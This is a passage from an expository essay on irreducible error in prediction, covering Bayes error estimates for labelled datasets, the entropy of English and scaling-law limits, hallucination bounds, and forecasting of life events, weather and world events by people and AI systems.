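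The key assumption is that an example with a higher true probability always has a higher soft label. The labels can otherwise be distorted, even far too cautious or too confident. Under this assumption, the error of the estimate from n examples shrinks at least as fast as 1/n^(1/3), so halving it takes at most about eight times as many examples. Random noise in the soft labels adds an error roughly proportional to the size of the noise, provided the distortion doesn't squeeze different probabilities too close together. A constant predictor breaks the assumption because it doesn't rank the examples.

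It is hard to check any of these methods on real data, where the true Bayes error is unknown. Renggli, Rimanic and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Bayes Error Estimators on Real-World Datasets with FeeBee*, get around this by adding a known amount of noise. If a share ρ of the labels in a two-class problem is replaced with fair coin flips, the Bayes error changes from R to

ρ/2 + (1 − ρ)R.

R lies between 0 and the error E of the best available model. At ρ = 0.4 and E = 0.1, for example, the new Bayes error must be between 0.20 and 0.26. At each noise level, the test penalizes an estimator for estimates outside the corresponding range, but it doesn't distinguish good estimates from bad ones within that range.

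Ushio and colleagues ran this test on six real datasets. Isotonic calibration and Platt scaling, which fits an S-shaped curve to the labels, were among the best methods on most of them. Beta calibration did much worse on several. On a dataset of clothing images, its estimates were outside the range by an average of 0.088, compared with 0.002 for isotonic calibration.

### A network that scored below the estimate

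Ishida and colleagues used CIFAR-10H, a dataset of human labels for CIFAR-10, to estimate the Bayes error for four ways of merging the ten classes into two, such as animals and artefacts. In all four cases, the Vision Transformer's test error was lower than the estimate, which should be impossible if the estimate is accurate.

Ishida and colleagues first suspected that the network had overfitted to the test set. About 3% of CIFAR-10's test images have exact or near copies in the training data, so they tested the network on a version without the copies, where its error was slightly higher. They also tested it on a new set of similar images, where its error was much higher. The network may have overfitted somewhat, but its error was below the estimate even on the new images.

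The explanation was that the two sets of labels came from different processes. CIFAR-10's creators searched the internet for the name of each class, shrank the resulting images to 32 by 32 pixels, and asked people to remove mislabelled ones. The original label therefore reflects the search term that found the full-size picture. The CIFAR-10H annotators saw only the shrunken image and had to choose among ten classes. They were less certain and so disagreed more, which the formula counted as noise.

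To make a fair comparison, Ishida and colleagues drew a new test label for each image from the CIFAR-10H annotators' answers and repeated this 20 times. If 80% of annotators put an image in one class, a network that chooses that class is wrong 20% of the time on that image. On these labels, the Vision Transformer's error was about equal to the estimated Bayes error or slightly above it. Ishida and colleagues conclude that the network has reached the limit for CIFAR-10H, or is about to. This limit applies to predicting a random annotator's answer about a shrunken image, and it includes the error caused by any careless answers.

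The mismatch also makes the bias figure of 0.00276 less reliable. It assumes a Bayes error of at most 0.05%, but the network achieved that error rate on the original labels, not the annotators'. If the Bayes error for the annotators' labels could be as high as 0.5%, the same formula would allow a bias of up to about 0.0095.

Isotonic calibration can correct the estimate in the other direction by using the original labels to adjust the annotators' shares. When Ushio and colleagues did this, the estimate became a much more plausible limit for the original labels.

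A score below the estimated Bayes error may also be due to luck on a small test set or to test answers that leaked into training. New test cases help check for both, while new labels from the same annotators help check for a mismatch like the one in CIFAR-10H.

### Clothing and conference papers

Ishida and colleagues avoided the mismatch from the start in their next comparison, which used Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small greyscale images of clothing. They paid people to label its 10,000 test images, discarded answers that came suspiciously fast, and kept about 67 labels per image. The task was to separate shirts, T-shirts, pullovers, dresses and coats from everything else.

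The estimated Bayes error was 3.48%. An ordinary image network, tested on labels drawn from the same annotators, had an error of 3.85%. About nine tenths of its error was irreducible, and the remaining 0.37 percentage points were excess. The true excess may be smaller, because estimates of the Bayes error from a limited number of labels are too low on average.

They also estimated how predictable acceptance decisions are at ICLR, a large machine learning conference. For each paper, they averaged the reviewers' scores, giving more weight to confident reviewers, and used Platt scaling to turn the average into a probability of acceptance. The estimated Bayes error ranged from 6.8% in 2017 to 9.6% in 2022, and was 8.0% in 2023.

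These figures assume that the official who decides on a paper in effect flips a coin weighted by its average score. But the official can also read the reviews and the paper. If those affect the decision, a predictor that used them could do better than the estimate. The estimate would then be the limit only for predictors that use the average score alone.

Ushio and colleagues, who extended the data to 2025, describe the Bayes error as the chance that an ideal reviewer would reject a good paper or accept a bad one. This interpretation also assumes that the conference's decisions reflect which papers are good. If ICLR accepted exactly the papers with an average score above 6, the Bayes error would be zero, even if the scores had nothing to do with quality.

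### When the verdict depends on the estimator

Both image datasets had at least 47 labels per example, but many datasets have only a few. In *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation*, Inoshita (August 2026) examined GoEmotions, which contains about 58,000 texts labelled with emotions by an average of 3.4 people each. With so few labels, the share for each emotion is a very rough estimate, and the entropy calculated from these shares can be too low by about 1 bit.

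Inoshita grouped the emotions into seven classes and tested how well a public classifier predicted a randomly chosen annotator's label. It was wrong 38.8% of the time. Inoshita estimated the Bayes error from half of each text's annotators and measured the classifier's error on the other half, so that no label was used for both.

The share of the error that appeared irreducible depended heavily on the method. Treating the label shares as the true probabilities gave about 52%. Using a statistical model to estimate and remove the disagreement due to annotators' mistakes reduced this to about 38%. Methods that correct for the small number of labels gave between 90% and 103%. The same classifier could therefore seem to have a lot of room for improvement or none at all. Inoshita treats a figure above 100% as a warning of a faulty estimate, leaked test labels or mismatched labels, rather than as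 evidence of superhuman performance.

The result also depended on the classifier. Across five models with error rates from 38% to 53%, one estimator's value for the irreducible share of the error ranged from 73% to 101%. The only conclusion that held across the methods was that at least about a third of the original classifier's error is irreducible for predictors that see only the text and have to match these annotators.

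More labels per text make the estimates more consistent. The lowest and highest estimates of the Bayes error were about 10 percentage points apart for GoEmotions, with its emotions grouped into four classes, and about 5 points apart for BRIGHTER, another emotion dataset, which has about 8.5 annotators per text.

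## Is there a limit to how well a language model can predict text?

Averaging soft labels requires several labels for the same input, and text rarely provides them. A passage of a few dozen words usually occurs only once, so nobody can count how often each continuation follows it. Researchers instead measure how well people and models predict text, and try to estimate how much better a perfect predictor could do.

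A language model reads the tokens so far, called the *context*, and gives a probability to every possible next token. Training lowers the average log loss of these predictions. The irreducible part of this loss is the entropy of the next token given the context, which varies a lot between contexts. The next word is almost certain after "The capital of France is", but it depends on the writer after "My favourite colour is".

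### Why text differs from coin flips

Unlike tosses of a coin of known bias, the words in a text help to predict later ones, so a longer context can lower the average entropy. The last few letters narrow down the spelling, while earlier paragraphs reveal the subject and the writer's style.

Scheibner, Smith and Bialek (2025), in *Large language models and the entropy of English*, measured this effect with four open models. On English web pages, the log loss per character kept falling as the context grew to about 10,000 characters, the longest they tried. About half of the fall in the models' average uncertainty came from a growing share of tokens that the models could predict with near certainty. Poems had a higher loss, which seemed to level off, though this may reflect the models' training data as much as poetry itself.

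A model's loss is only an upper bound on the entropy, so a falling loss could also mean that the model makes poor use of short contexts. But Scheibner and colleagues also counted characters in the text, without a model, and found weak correlations between single characters thousands of places apart. These correlations don't show how much the distant characters help prediction once the nearer ones are known.

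*Scaling limit of the Random Language Model* offers an explanation for the slow decline. In this 2026 model of language, a predictor gradually learns which rules a particular text follows, and at long contexts most of the decline comes from reducing its remaining uncertainty about those rules. A forecaster learning a coin's bias improves similarly but soon gets close to the limit, whereas nobody has found the level at which the entropy of ordinary prose stops falling. Any figure for "the entropy of English" therefore needs a stated context length and kind of text.

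### From a guessing game to scaling laws

Claude Shannon made the first well-known estimate of the entropy of English in 1951. People read part of a passage and guessed the next letter until they got it right, and Shannon recorded the number of guesses. An identical guesser could reconstruct the passage from those numbers, so their entropy is an upper bound on the text's entropy. Shannon also calculated a lower bound from the same numbers. With 100 letters of context, the upper and lower bounds were about 1.3 and 0.6 bits per letter.

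Scheibner and colleagues recount that Shannon thought the entropy per character levelled off at around 100 characters of context. Wolfgang Hilberg later argued that the same data fit a decline proportional to 1/√N, where N is the number of characters of context. If that decline continued forever, the entropy per character would approach zero. The new measurements don't rule this out, but the decline at long contexts is much slower than Hilberg's formula predicts.

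Modern estimates usually come from *scaling laws*, formulas that relate a model's loss to its size and training data. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind published the best-known one, named after their Chinchilla model:

L(N, D) = E + a/N^α + b/D^β,

where N is now the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The second term shrinks as models grow, and the third shrinks as the training data grow. E is what remains when both are unlimited, so many researchers read it as the entropy of text. Hoffmann and colleagues put it at 1.69 nats per token, which is roughly 0.5 to 0.6 bits per character if a token has four or five characters.

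### Why the constant is fragile

To fit a scaling law, researchers train many models of different sizes on different amounts of data, then search for the values of E, a, b, α and β that best match the measured losses. E is the loss at which the fitted curve would flatten out, far beyond the largest model in the experiment, so nobody observes it directly.

Curves with very different limits can look almost the same over the measured range. The table shows two invented examples, 0.32 + 0.20/N^0.25 and 0.26 + 0.26/N^0.162, where N is in billions of parameters. Both ignore the data term.

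| Parameters | First curve | Second curve |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 0.520 | 0.520 |
| 10 billion | 0.432 | 0.439 |
| 100 billion | 0.383 | 0.383 |
| 10 trillion | 0.340 | 0.318 |
| Unlimited | 0.320 | 0.260 |

Between 1 billion and 100 billion parameters, the curves never differ by more than about 0.007. Random variation between training runs, or a slightly wrong formula, could easily hide a gap that small.

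The right formula is also uncertain. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo, 2026) compared a single power law for the excess loss with a sum of two, and neither was consistently better at predicting the losses of models left out of the fit. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* derives a different law, in which only the larger of the size and data terms counts because the scarcer resource limits performance.

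Models sometimes beat an assumed limit. In one comparison, Ravanbakhsh and colleagues assume an irreducible loss of 0.437 nats per byte on C4, a collection of web pages from 2019. (A byte is one character in most English text, and losses per byte can be compared between models that divide text into different tokens.) Two open models, GLM-4.5-Base and DeepSeek-V3-Base, had losses of 0.417 and 0.430 on the same text. Either the assumed limit was too high, or the models had seen some of these pages in training.

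### How close are the best open models?

To reduce the risk of such overlap, Ravanbakhsh and colleagues made their main estimate on web pages from an August 2026 crawl. They used 96 passages of about 1,000 tokens and fitted one shared value of E to 28 groups of models from five families. The best fit was 0.317 nats per byte, with a range of 0.260 to 0.334.

Ravanbakhsh and colleagues obtained the range by fixing E at a series of values and refitting the rest of the formula each time. Values from 0.260 to 0.352 gave a squared error within about 26% of the lowest. They then lowered the top of the range to 0.334 because DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base had already reached that loss. They call this a sensitivity range instead of a confidence interval, partly because it leaves out the error from testing on a limited sample of text.

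| Open model | Loss (nats per byte) | Excess if E = 0.317 | Excess if E = 0.260 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base | 0.334 | 0.016 | 0.074 |
| Kimi-K2-Base | 0.340 | 0.023 | 0.080 |
| GLM-4.5-Base | 0.353 | 0.035 | 0.092 |
| DeepSeek-V3-Base | 0.366 | 0.048 | 0.105 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.395 | 0.078 | 0.135 |

On the central estimate, about 5% of the best model's loss is excess. The excess is 22% at the bottom of the range and zero at the top, but only because the top is set at that model's own loss.

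Ravanbakhsh and colleagues use a separate estimate for their experiments with small models that read text one byte at a time. These models see at most 512 bytes of context and train on web pages chosen for educational quality. The estimated irreducible loss is 0.593 bits per byte, and the best open model, Kimi-K2-Base, reaches 0.638. In nats, the estimate is 0.411, compared with 0.317 for recent web pages. Shorter contexts should raise the irreducible loss, but the texts also differ, so the difference between the two estimates doesn't measure the effect of context alone.

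Some excess loss can be detected without estimating E. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues tested three 9.7-billion-parameter models trained in the same way from different random starting points. The models' average loss on the recent pages was 0.446 nats per byte, and combining their forecasts lowered it to 0.435. The combined forecast uses the same context, so it can't beat the irreducible loss either. At least 0.011 of the average loss was therefore excess. Under the central estimate of E, the full excess is 0.129, so most of it would come from errors that the three models share.

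### What does a scaling law measure?

More training data may lower the loss mainly by letting a model use longer contexts. *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026) starts from the fact that the correlation between tokens n places apart falls roughly as 1/n^β. In a training set of P tokens, chance produces false correlations of about 1/√P. A model can learn only from real correlations larger than these, so the length of context it can use grows as P^(1/(2β)).

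Cagnetta and colleagues also assume that the entropy approaches its limit in proportion to 1/n^γ as the context grows. From these two patterns, they predict that the excess loss falls in proportion to 1/P^(γ/(2β)). They measured γ as about 0.33 on simple computer-written stories, where doubling the context removes about 20% of the entropy above the limit, and about 0.27 on Wikipedia articles, where it removes about 17%. Small transformers trained from scratch on the same texts improved at close to the predicted rates.

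In this theory, the limit is the entropy with unlimited context. A model that can read only 1,000 tokens levels off at a higher loss, however much data it trains on. A formula with no constant term matched the results well over the contexts that Cagnetta and colleagues tested, so those results don't show that the limit is above zero.

In *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?*, Yan, Wei and colleagues (2025) question whether the total loss follows a power law in model size. They rank all tokens by the probability a model gives them and note the rank of the token that came next. The entropy of these ranks, which they call *error-entropy*, is the quantity Shannon calculated from people's guesses. The rest of the loss depends on the probabilities the model assigns to the ranks.

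Across 32 models, only error-entropy followed a reliable power law. It made up a smaller share of the loss in larger models, which could explain why the loss of very large models falls more slowly than scaling laws predict. If the other parts of the loss don't shrink with size, a constant fitted to the total loss would include them as well as the entropy of text. With all the models combined, though, a power law explained only slightly more of the variation in error-entropy on Wikipedia text (86%) than in the total loss (84%). On C4, the total loss fitted slightly better in two of the three model families.

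### Facts that look random

Some tokens, such as a stranger's birthday, are unpredictable to a model although nothing about them is random. If the model has never seen the date, it can do no better than spread its probability evenly over 365 days, which gives a loss of about 8.5 bits. The loss falls to almost zero once the model has memorized the date.

Researchers call such facts *arbitrary*, because no rule connects them to anything else the model has learned. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) contrasts them with *systematic* facts, which follow from underlying rules. A model can use the rules of multiplication to compute the product of two numbers it has never seen together, but it has no such rules for working out a person's birthday.

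A model's loss on arbitrary facts is excess loss if more text of the same kind would reveal them. Some facts never appear in training text, so a model can't learn them from a larger sample, although it could look them up in a register or ask the person they concern.

### From unknown facts to false statements

Language models often state such facts anyway, and get them wrong. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates, all wrong.

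Their explanation uses an idealized training set that contains no false statements. Each question has one correct answer, chosen at random and unrelated to the others, and the text responds with either that answer or "I don't know". The argument then has three steps:

1. Count the questions that the text answers exactly once, and divide by the total number of training examples. This is the *singleton rate*. By a method due to Alan Turing, it estimates the chance that the next answer in the text will be to a question that the training data never answered.
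2. The model has no information about these answers. If it names a birthday, it is wrong 364 times out of 365.
3. Training on log loss teaches the model to give an answer about as often as the text does. It therefore names dates for strangers too, and nearly all of them are false.

The resulting bound holds with a probability of at least 99%:

error rate ≥ s − 2/m − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ.

Here s is the singleton rate, m is the smallest number of wrong answers to any question (364 for birthdays), and N is the number of training examples. The last term, δ, measures one kind of miscalibration. For all responses to which the model gives a probability above 1/m, it is the difference between their total probability under the model and their total probability in the text.

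With 100 million examples, a singleton rate of 20%, and δ equal to zero, the error rate is at least 18.0%. Kalai and colleagues also prove that a calibrated model could keep it to about 20.1%, so the bound is nearly as high as possible. With only 10,000 examples, the third term is 0.90 and the bound is useless. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the 2026 journal version of the paper, points out that the bound is also uninformative for facts that appear many times, such as the capitals of countries, which models rarely get wrong.

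An earlier version of the bound, in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), left out questions and "I don't know" responses. In follow-up simulations in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025), false statements rose roughly in line with the share of facts that appeared once in the training data. Giving extra weight to about 6% of the training examples made the models less calibrated and, in some cases, halved their false statements.

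### Are false statements unavoidable?

A model can avoid making false statements despite the bound if δ is large enough. A model that always responds "I don't know" makes no false statements, but it gives that response far more often than it appears in the text. Kalai and colleagues describe a more useful example, a system that answers a fixed list of questions from a database, does arithmetic with a calculator, and otherwise responds "I don't know". They argue that errors are unavoidable only for calibrated models that imitate text, and that later training can change this behaviour.

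Kalai and colleagues blame the errors that remain after this training on how tests score answers. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so even a 1-in-365 guess raises the expected score. They propose stating a confidence threshold t in each question and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. Guessing then raises the expected score only if the guess has a probability above t of being right. At t = 0.9, for example, a wrong answer loses nine points.

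A model that declines to answer when its confidence is low also withholds some correct answers, because confidence doesn't perfectly separate right answers from wrong ones. In a simulation in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026), a well-calibrated model got 25% of its answers wrong. Reducing that error rate to 5% meant withholding 52% of its correct answers.

Other researchers question how much the theory explains. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) notes that Kalai and colleagues name both missing knowledge and the incentive to guess as causes, but don't measure them separately. *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality* (2026) attributes false statements to limited storage, so a model without room for every fact could make errors even about facts it has seen repeatedly. *Innovation* (2026) looks for the weakest condition that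 makes false statements unavoidable within the original theory. It proposes one that researchers can measure directly, unlike the miscalibration and share of unseen facts in the earlier bound.

### Ambiguous requests

A request can also leave out information that the answer depends on. If someone asks "Who won the race?" and could equally well mean either of two races with different winners, the best forecast gives each winner a probability of one half. The irreducible log loss is 1 bit, and it drops to zero once the person names the race, although the model hasn't changed.

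*Specification-Aware Predictive Uncertainty Decomposition* (Vashurin, Seleznyov and colleagues, 2026) divides the irreducible loss of a request into *specification uncertainty*, the part that a clarification would remove on average, and the part that would remain. Suppose a user asks for the result of a coin toss without saying which of two coins they used, one that lands heads 90% of the time or one that lands tails 90% of the time. If both coins are equally likely, the irreducible loss is 1 bit. Naming the coin removes 0.53 bits and leaves 0.47.

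In practice, they estimate specification uncertainty by generating possible clarifications and measuring how much the model's answers change. They tested whether this estimate could identify unclear questions. On questions missing necessary details, it had an AUC of 0.77 to 0.79, only slightly better than the 0.73 to 0.78 they got from the model's total uncertainty without clarifications. On naturally ambiguous questions, it reached 0.60 to 0.67, while total uncertainty was no better than chance. High total uncertainty can mean either that the model should ask for clarification or that it doesn't know the answer.

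Some requests have no single right answer, however many times they are clarified. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* distinguishes ambiguity that more information could resolve, such as a missing detail in a programming task, from subjective ambiguity, such as which ending is best for a story.

### Problems with one checkable answer

The entropy of text does not limit how good a model can become at mathematics or programming. A problem with one checkable answer has no noise, because the inputs alone determine the answer. This is true of multiplying numbers, checking whether a proof is valid, and checking whether a program meets a complete specification.

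The text of a solution can still be unpredictable. If programmers are equally likely to call a variable "total", "sum" or "result", a model's average loss on the name is at least 1.58 bits, but the program works with any of them. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* therefore treats all outputs that do the same job as equivalent. By that standard, formal proofs, arithmetic and fully specified programs have no irreducible error.

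A small change in average loss can also correspond to a large change in skill. Suppose that whether a 500-token solution reaches the right answer depends on one token. If a model raises the probability of the correct token from 0.5 to 0.99, its average loss falls by only 0.002 bits per token, but its success rate nearly doubles. A model could therefore be within a few percent of the irreducible loss of text and still have much room to improve at solving problems.

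A problem can have one correct answer and still be hard. When Kalai and colleagues asked how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten separate attempts. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons in writing before it answers, spelled out the word and correctly counted one. Since the question has only one correct answer, all of DeepSeek-V3's error was excess loss. Decrypting a message without the key can also have a single correct answer, but if the cipher is secure, no feasible amount of training or reasoning will enable a model to find it.

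## When forecasts of real events stop improving, have they reached the limit?

For most real events, such as next month's weather or a child's grades, nobody knows the true probabilities. Researchers often see only that the forecasts have stopped improving.

Forecasts can stop improving for several reasons. Suppose a forecaster's error rate stays at 0.35. If the outcomes come from a coin that lands heads 65% of the time, no improvement is possible. But the outcomes could also come from the two-input problem. In that case, the forecaster may not see the letter, may use a method that ignores it, or may have too few past cases to learn what it means. The error rate is the same in all four situations, so the forecaster cannot tell from it which remedy, if any, would help.

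### The Fragile Families Challenge

*Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues, 2020) describes a contest to predict outcomes for families in a study of children born in large American cities around 2000. The entrants had 12,942 variables on each of 4,242 families, mostly from surveys between the child's birth and age 9. They had to predict six outcomes at age 15: the child's grades and perseverance, eviction, material hardship, and whether the child's main carer had lost a job or taken part in job training. They also had the outcomes for half of the families to train on.

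The contest scored models by how much they reduced squared error compared with predicting the training average for everyone. On this scale, called R², predicting the average scores 0 and a perfect prediction scores 1. The best of 160 teams reached about 0.2 for grades and material hardship, and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. A simple regression with four variables was only slightly worse than the best entries and beat many of the others.

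A model can have a low R² even when it has learned something about the outcome. Suppose an event happens to 2% of the families in one half of a population and 10% in the other half. A predictor that knows each family's exact risk has an R² of only 0.03, because the event remains unlikely for everyone.

The teams used very different methods, but even the two most different entries were closer to each other than the best entry was to the truth. Combining entries brought no substantial improvement. These results are weak evidence that the teams had found everything there was to find, because models that learn little all make predictions close to the average, and so agree with one another whatever the reason for their failure. The teams also all had the same variables and the same families.

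Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues interviewed 73 people from 40 of the families to find out what the models had missed (*The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, 2024). They focused on grades and chose many children who had done much better or worse than the best model predicted. The main interviewer didn't know the child's predicted or actual grades.

Some of the causes they heard about arose after age 9, when the data used for the predictions ended. One girl's father died, her mother became depressed, and the girl began to struggle at school. A boy at an online school spent one term studying in the basement, where he often played video games. He reported a grade average of 1.75 on a scale from 1 to 4, while the model had predicted 3.15. Other causes were already present, but the surveys had missed them or recorded them too coarsely. An elderly neighbour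 had got one girl ready for school every morning. Another girl, who physically fought with her mother, could only tick "not very close", the lowest of four options.

These stories are explanations after the fact, and they don't prove that recording such things would improve predictions for other children. Lundberg and colleagues found no short list of extra variables that they thought would have helped much.

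They call the excess loss "learning error". More variables could reduce the irreducible error but make learning harder. A linear model with just 1,000 variables and all their pairwise interactions has 500,500 coefficients to estimate, and the contest provided grades for 2,121 training cases. The interviews can't show how much of the error was irreducible and how much was learning error.

### Predicting births with millions of records

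*Births are difficult to predict* (Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues, 2026) reports a contest with far more data, in which 147 researchers tried to predict which Dutch residents aged 18 to 45 would have a child between 2021 and 2023. Some teams trained models on government register data for about four million people. Others trained models on detailed survey data, with known outcomes for only 987 people.

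The contest scored entries by F1, which combines the share of predicted births that happened with the share of actual births that the model predicted. A perfect model scores 1. The best register model scored 0.59 and the best survey model 0.76. Births were more common in the survey sample, which explains part of the difference. But the register model also had a higher squared error when both models predicted the same people.

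The register model improved very little beyond 100,000 training cases. A transformer and a language model, both trained on people's life histories, did no better than a standard method that combines many decision trees. This plateau was partly due to the registers not recording whether and when people wanted a child, and millions more records would not have supplied that information. The survey did ask about it, and a model that used this answer alone scored 0.64 on the survey sample. Someone with only the registers could easily have mistaken the plateau for the limit of how well births can be predicted.

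Sivak and colleagues also estimated how much chance would remain if the important inputs were known. Each real couple has only one outcome, so they used a simulation, in which couples with identical characteristics can have different outcomes. In the simulation, couples who want a child conceive in a random month, and some pregnancies and some contraception fail. A model given everyone's age, partnership status and intentions scored 0.86 on the simulated survey sample when contraceptive failure was assumed to cause 17% of births, and 0.94 when it was assumed to cause 1%. On these figures, chance in conception and pregnancy explains between a quarter and somewhat over half of the gap between the best survey score and 1.

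Medical or genetic data might raise this ceiling by predicting some of what the simulation treats as random. Better contraception would also raise it, by making births less random. But the ceiling could also be lower, because the simulation leaves out job losses, separations and changes of mind, which would make births harder to predict.

### How far ahead is the weather predictable?

Many meteorologists have long thought that forecasts of each day's weather can't be useful beyond about two weeks. *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (Vonich and Hakim, 2025) traces the figure to a 1966 report by Charney and colleagues, who found that errors in an early computer model doubled every five days.

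If errors doubled steadily every five days, halving the initial error would always add another five days to the forecast, and there would be no fixed horizon. Edward Lorenz argued for a fixed horizon in 1969 on the grounds that errors at small scales grow faster, so each improvement in measurement adds less time than the one before. If the first halving added five days, the second two and a half, and so on, all the halvings together would add only ten days.

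Researchers later found a somewhat longer horizon. When they ran detailed physics-based models from almost identical starting conditions, the differences between runs stopped growing after about 17 days at middle latitudes and more than 20 days in the tropics.

Vonich and Hakim tested the limit with GraphCast, a neural network trained on weather records from 1979 to 2015. They ran a forecast from the recorded weather at a given time in 2020, compared it with the weather that followed, and repeatedly adjusted the starting conditions to reduce the error. Across 732 starting times, the adjustments reduced the error at ten days by 86% on average. For 61 of these times, they adjusted the starting conditions to fit the next 32 days of weather, and the forecasts remained useful by a common standard for 27.5 days.

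The method uses the future weather to choose the starting conditions, so it can't produce a real forecast. Vonich and Hakim claim only that some starting conditions let a model follow the weather for a month.

That is weaker evidence of predictability than it may seem. A chaotic system that doubles a number at each step can reproduce any sequence of coin flips if the starting number's binary digits match the flips. Finding that number after the flips doesn't make them predictable. The weather experiment is similar in that fitting more than 14 days required calculations with about twice as many digits.

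It also differs from the coin flips in ways that favour Vonich and Hakim. The starting conditions contain only about 1.6% as many numbers as the weather they had to reproduce. The adjustments were about as large as ordinary errors in weather records, and on average they strengthened a tropical circulation that other evidence suggests the records understate. But applying this average adjustment to every forecast reduced the error by only 1–2%. Almost all of the improvement came from adjustments specific to each date, which depended on knowing the weather that followed.

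Vonich and Hakim tried the adjusted conditions in Pangu-Weather, a different neural network. Its error at four days fell by 21% on average, compared with 62% for GraphCast, and some of its forecasts got worse. Pangu-Weather could use only part of the adjusted data, which may explain some of the difference. Vonich and Hakim conclude that some of the adjustments compensated for GraphCast's errors instead of correcting the recorded weather.

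These networks may also be unable to measure the atmosphere's limit, because tiny errors grow much more slowly in them than in physics-based models. In *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026) attribute this to training data that leave out small, fast-changing features. They compared versions of Pangu-Weather with different time steps. Tiny errors grew slowly with 24-hour steps, and forecasts were useful for 9.3 days. With one-hour steps, the errors grew rapidly and forecasts were useful for only 2.0 days.

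They suggest that a coarse model forecasts well because it learns the average effect of small disturbances without simulating them. If so, slow error growth in the model doesn't show that errors grow slowly in the atmosphere. Vonich and Hakim suggest instead that small disturbances may have little effect on large weather patterns, in which case the networks correctly leave them out.

A fairer test would choose the starting conditions using only earlier measurements, then compare the forecasts with later weather. If the forecasts stayed useful well beyond two weeks, the old limit would be wrong, even if the model had faults. If they didn't, forecasts from better measurements might still do so.

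### AI and human forecasters

Entrants in forecasting contests predict such things as whether a government will fall by a certain date. Their forecasts are often scored by squared error, called the *Brier score*. AI systems have recently caught up with very good human forecasters in these contests. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) scores teams of AI systems against professional forecasters at Metaculus, a forecasting website. A negative score means the professionals were ahead.

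| Season | AI team's score against professionals |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The professionals' lead in the latest contest is far too small to distinguish from chance (p = 0.94). The earlier rows also show that a plateau can be misleading, since the AI teams came no closer overall for four seasons before better systems closed almost the whole gap. In 2025 the forecaster Robert de Neufville thought that language models might be the wrong tool for forecasting. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) judged them close to the best human forecasters, having by then begun working with an AI forecasting company.

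ForecastBench, another comparison, gives a similar picture. In October 2025, Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* gave the best model a Brier score of 0.101, against 0.081 for superforecasters, a group of people with excellent forecasting records. By July 2026, according to Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, several AI systems were statistically level with them. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the human scores come from a single round in 2024. (Good Judgment sells human forecasts, but the institute acknowledges the same weakness.)

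### The best possible score

The Brier score is a squared error, so its lowest expected value is the average of p(1 − p), where p is the true probability of each event given the information available. That average is 0.09 if every probability is 0.1 or 0.9, but only about 0.02 if every probability is 0.02 or 0.98. The limit therefore depends heavily on the choice of questions. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) reports that the market price is within five percentage points of 0% or 100% on about half of ForecastBench's questions from prediction markets.

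Forecasts and outcomes alone can't show whether forecasters have reached the limit. Suppose a forecaster gives each of 1,000 events a probability of 10%, and 100 of them happen, for a Brier score of 0.09. All of that error is irreducible if each event really had a 10% chance, but it is all excess if the available information was enough to identify the 100 events in advance. The forecasts and outcomes are the same in both cases. Repeating each event many times would distinguish the cases, but events such as elections can't be repeated.

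Comparing forecasters can reveal some of the excess error. On 57 market questions, the superforecasters in Dominus's analysis had a Brier score of 0.083, compared with 0.100 for market prices. If that lead isn't luck, the market's excess error was at least 0.017. On 3,175 questions, market prices had a Brier score of 0.084, which fell to 0.077 ten days later, so at least some of the earlier error was due to things people had not yet found out.

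### Does agreement show that forecasters have reached the limit?

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan have argued that trained people are already close to the irreducible error in forecasting geopolitical events, and they predict that AI won't do meaningfully better. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, published in July 2026, the writer Scott Alexander proposes to watch what happens once AI matches the best people. Leveling off there would support Kapoor and Narayanan, while further improvement would show that they are wrong.

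The results so far are consistent with AI systems either approaching a limit or passing the human level and continuing to improve. By November, Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, considered AI equal to or better than top forecasters on traditional questions. Alexander says it is less clear how well AI can predict what would happen *if* some other event occurred.

Levelling off would be stronger evidence of a limit if people and AI systems worked independently, but they often share information. ForecastBench gives its entrants a recent market price. The benchmark's own test models did barely better than answering 50% every time when they weren't given the price, and much better when they were, though still worse than if they had copied it. Dominus found that 442 of 527 entries were significantly worse than the price and none was clearly better, after correcting for the number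 of comparisons. Betting markets are also hard to beat in sport. *AI World Cup 2026* (2026) describes a project in which none of four AI agents had a better Brier score than the betting market on the 2026 football World Cup.

Different methods can also fail together because they all lack the same information. *Evolving with Open Worlds* (2026) compared eight AI forecasters and a prediction market on the 2026 Nobel Prize in Physics, which went to Francis Halzen. Only one of the nine listed Halzen, with a probability of 1%. All nine scored worse than a forecaster who gave every candidate a probability of zero. Members of the prize committee could have done far better, because they knew which candidates they favoured.

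### Does unpredictability limit what AI can do?

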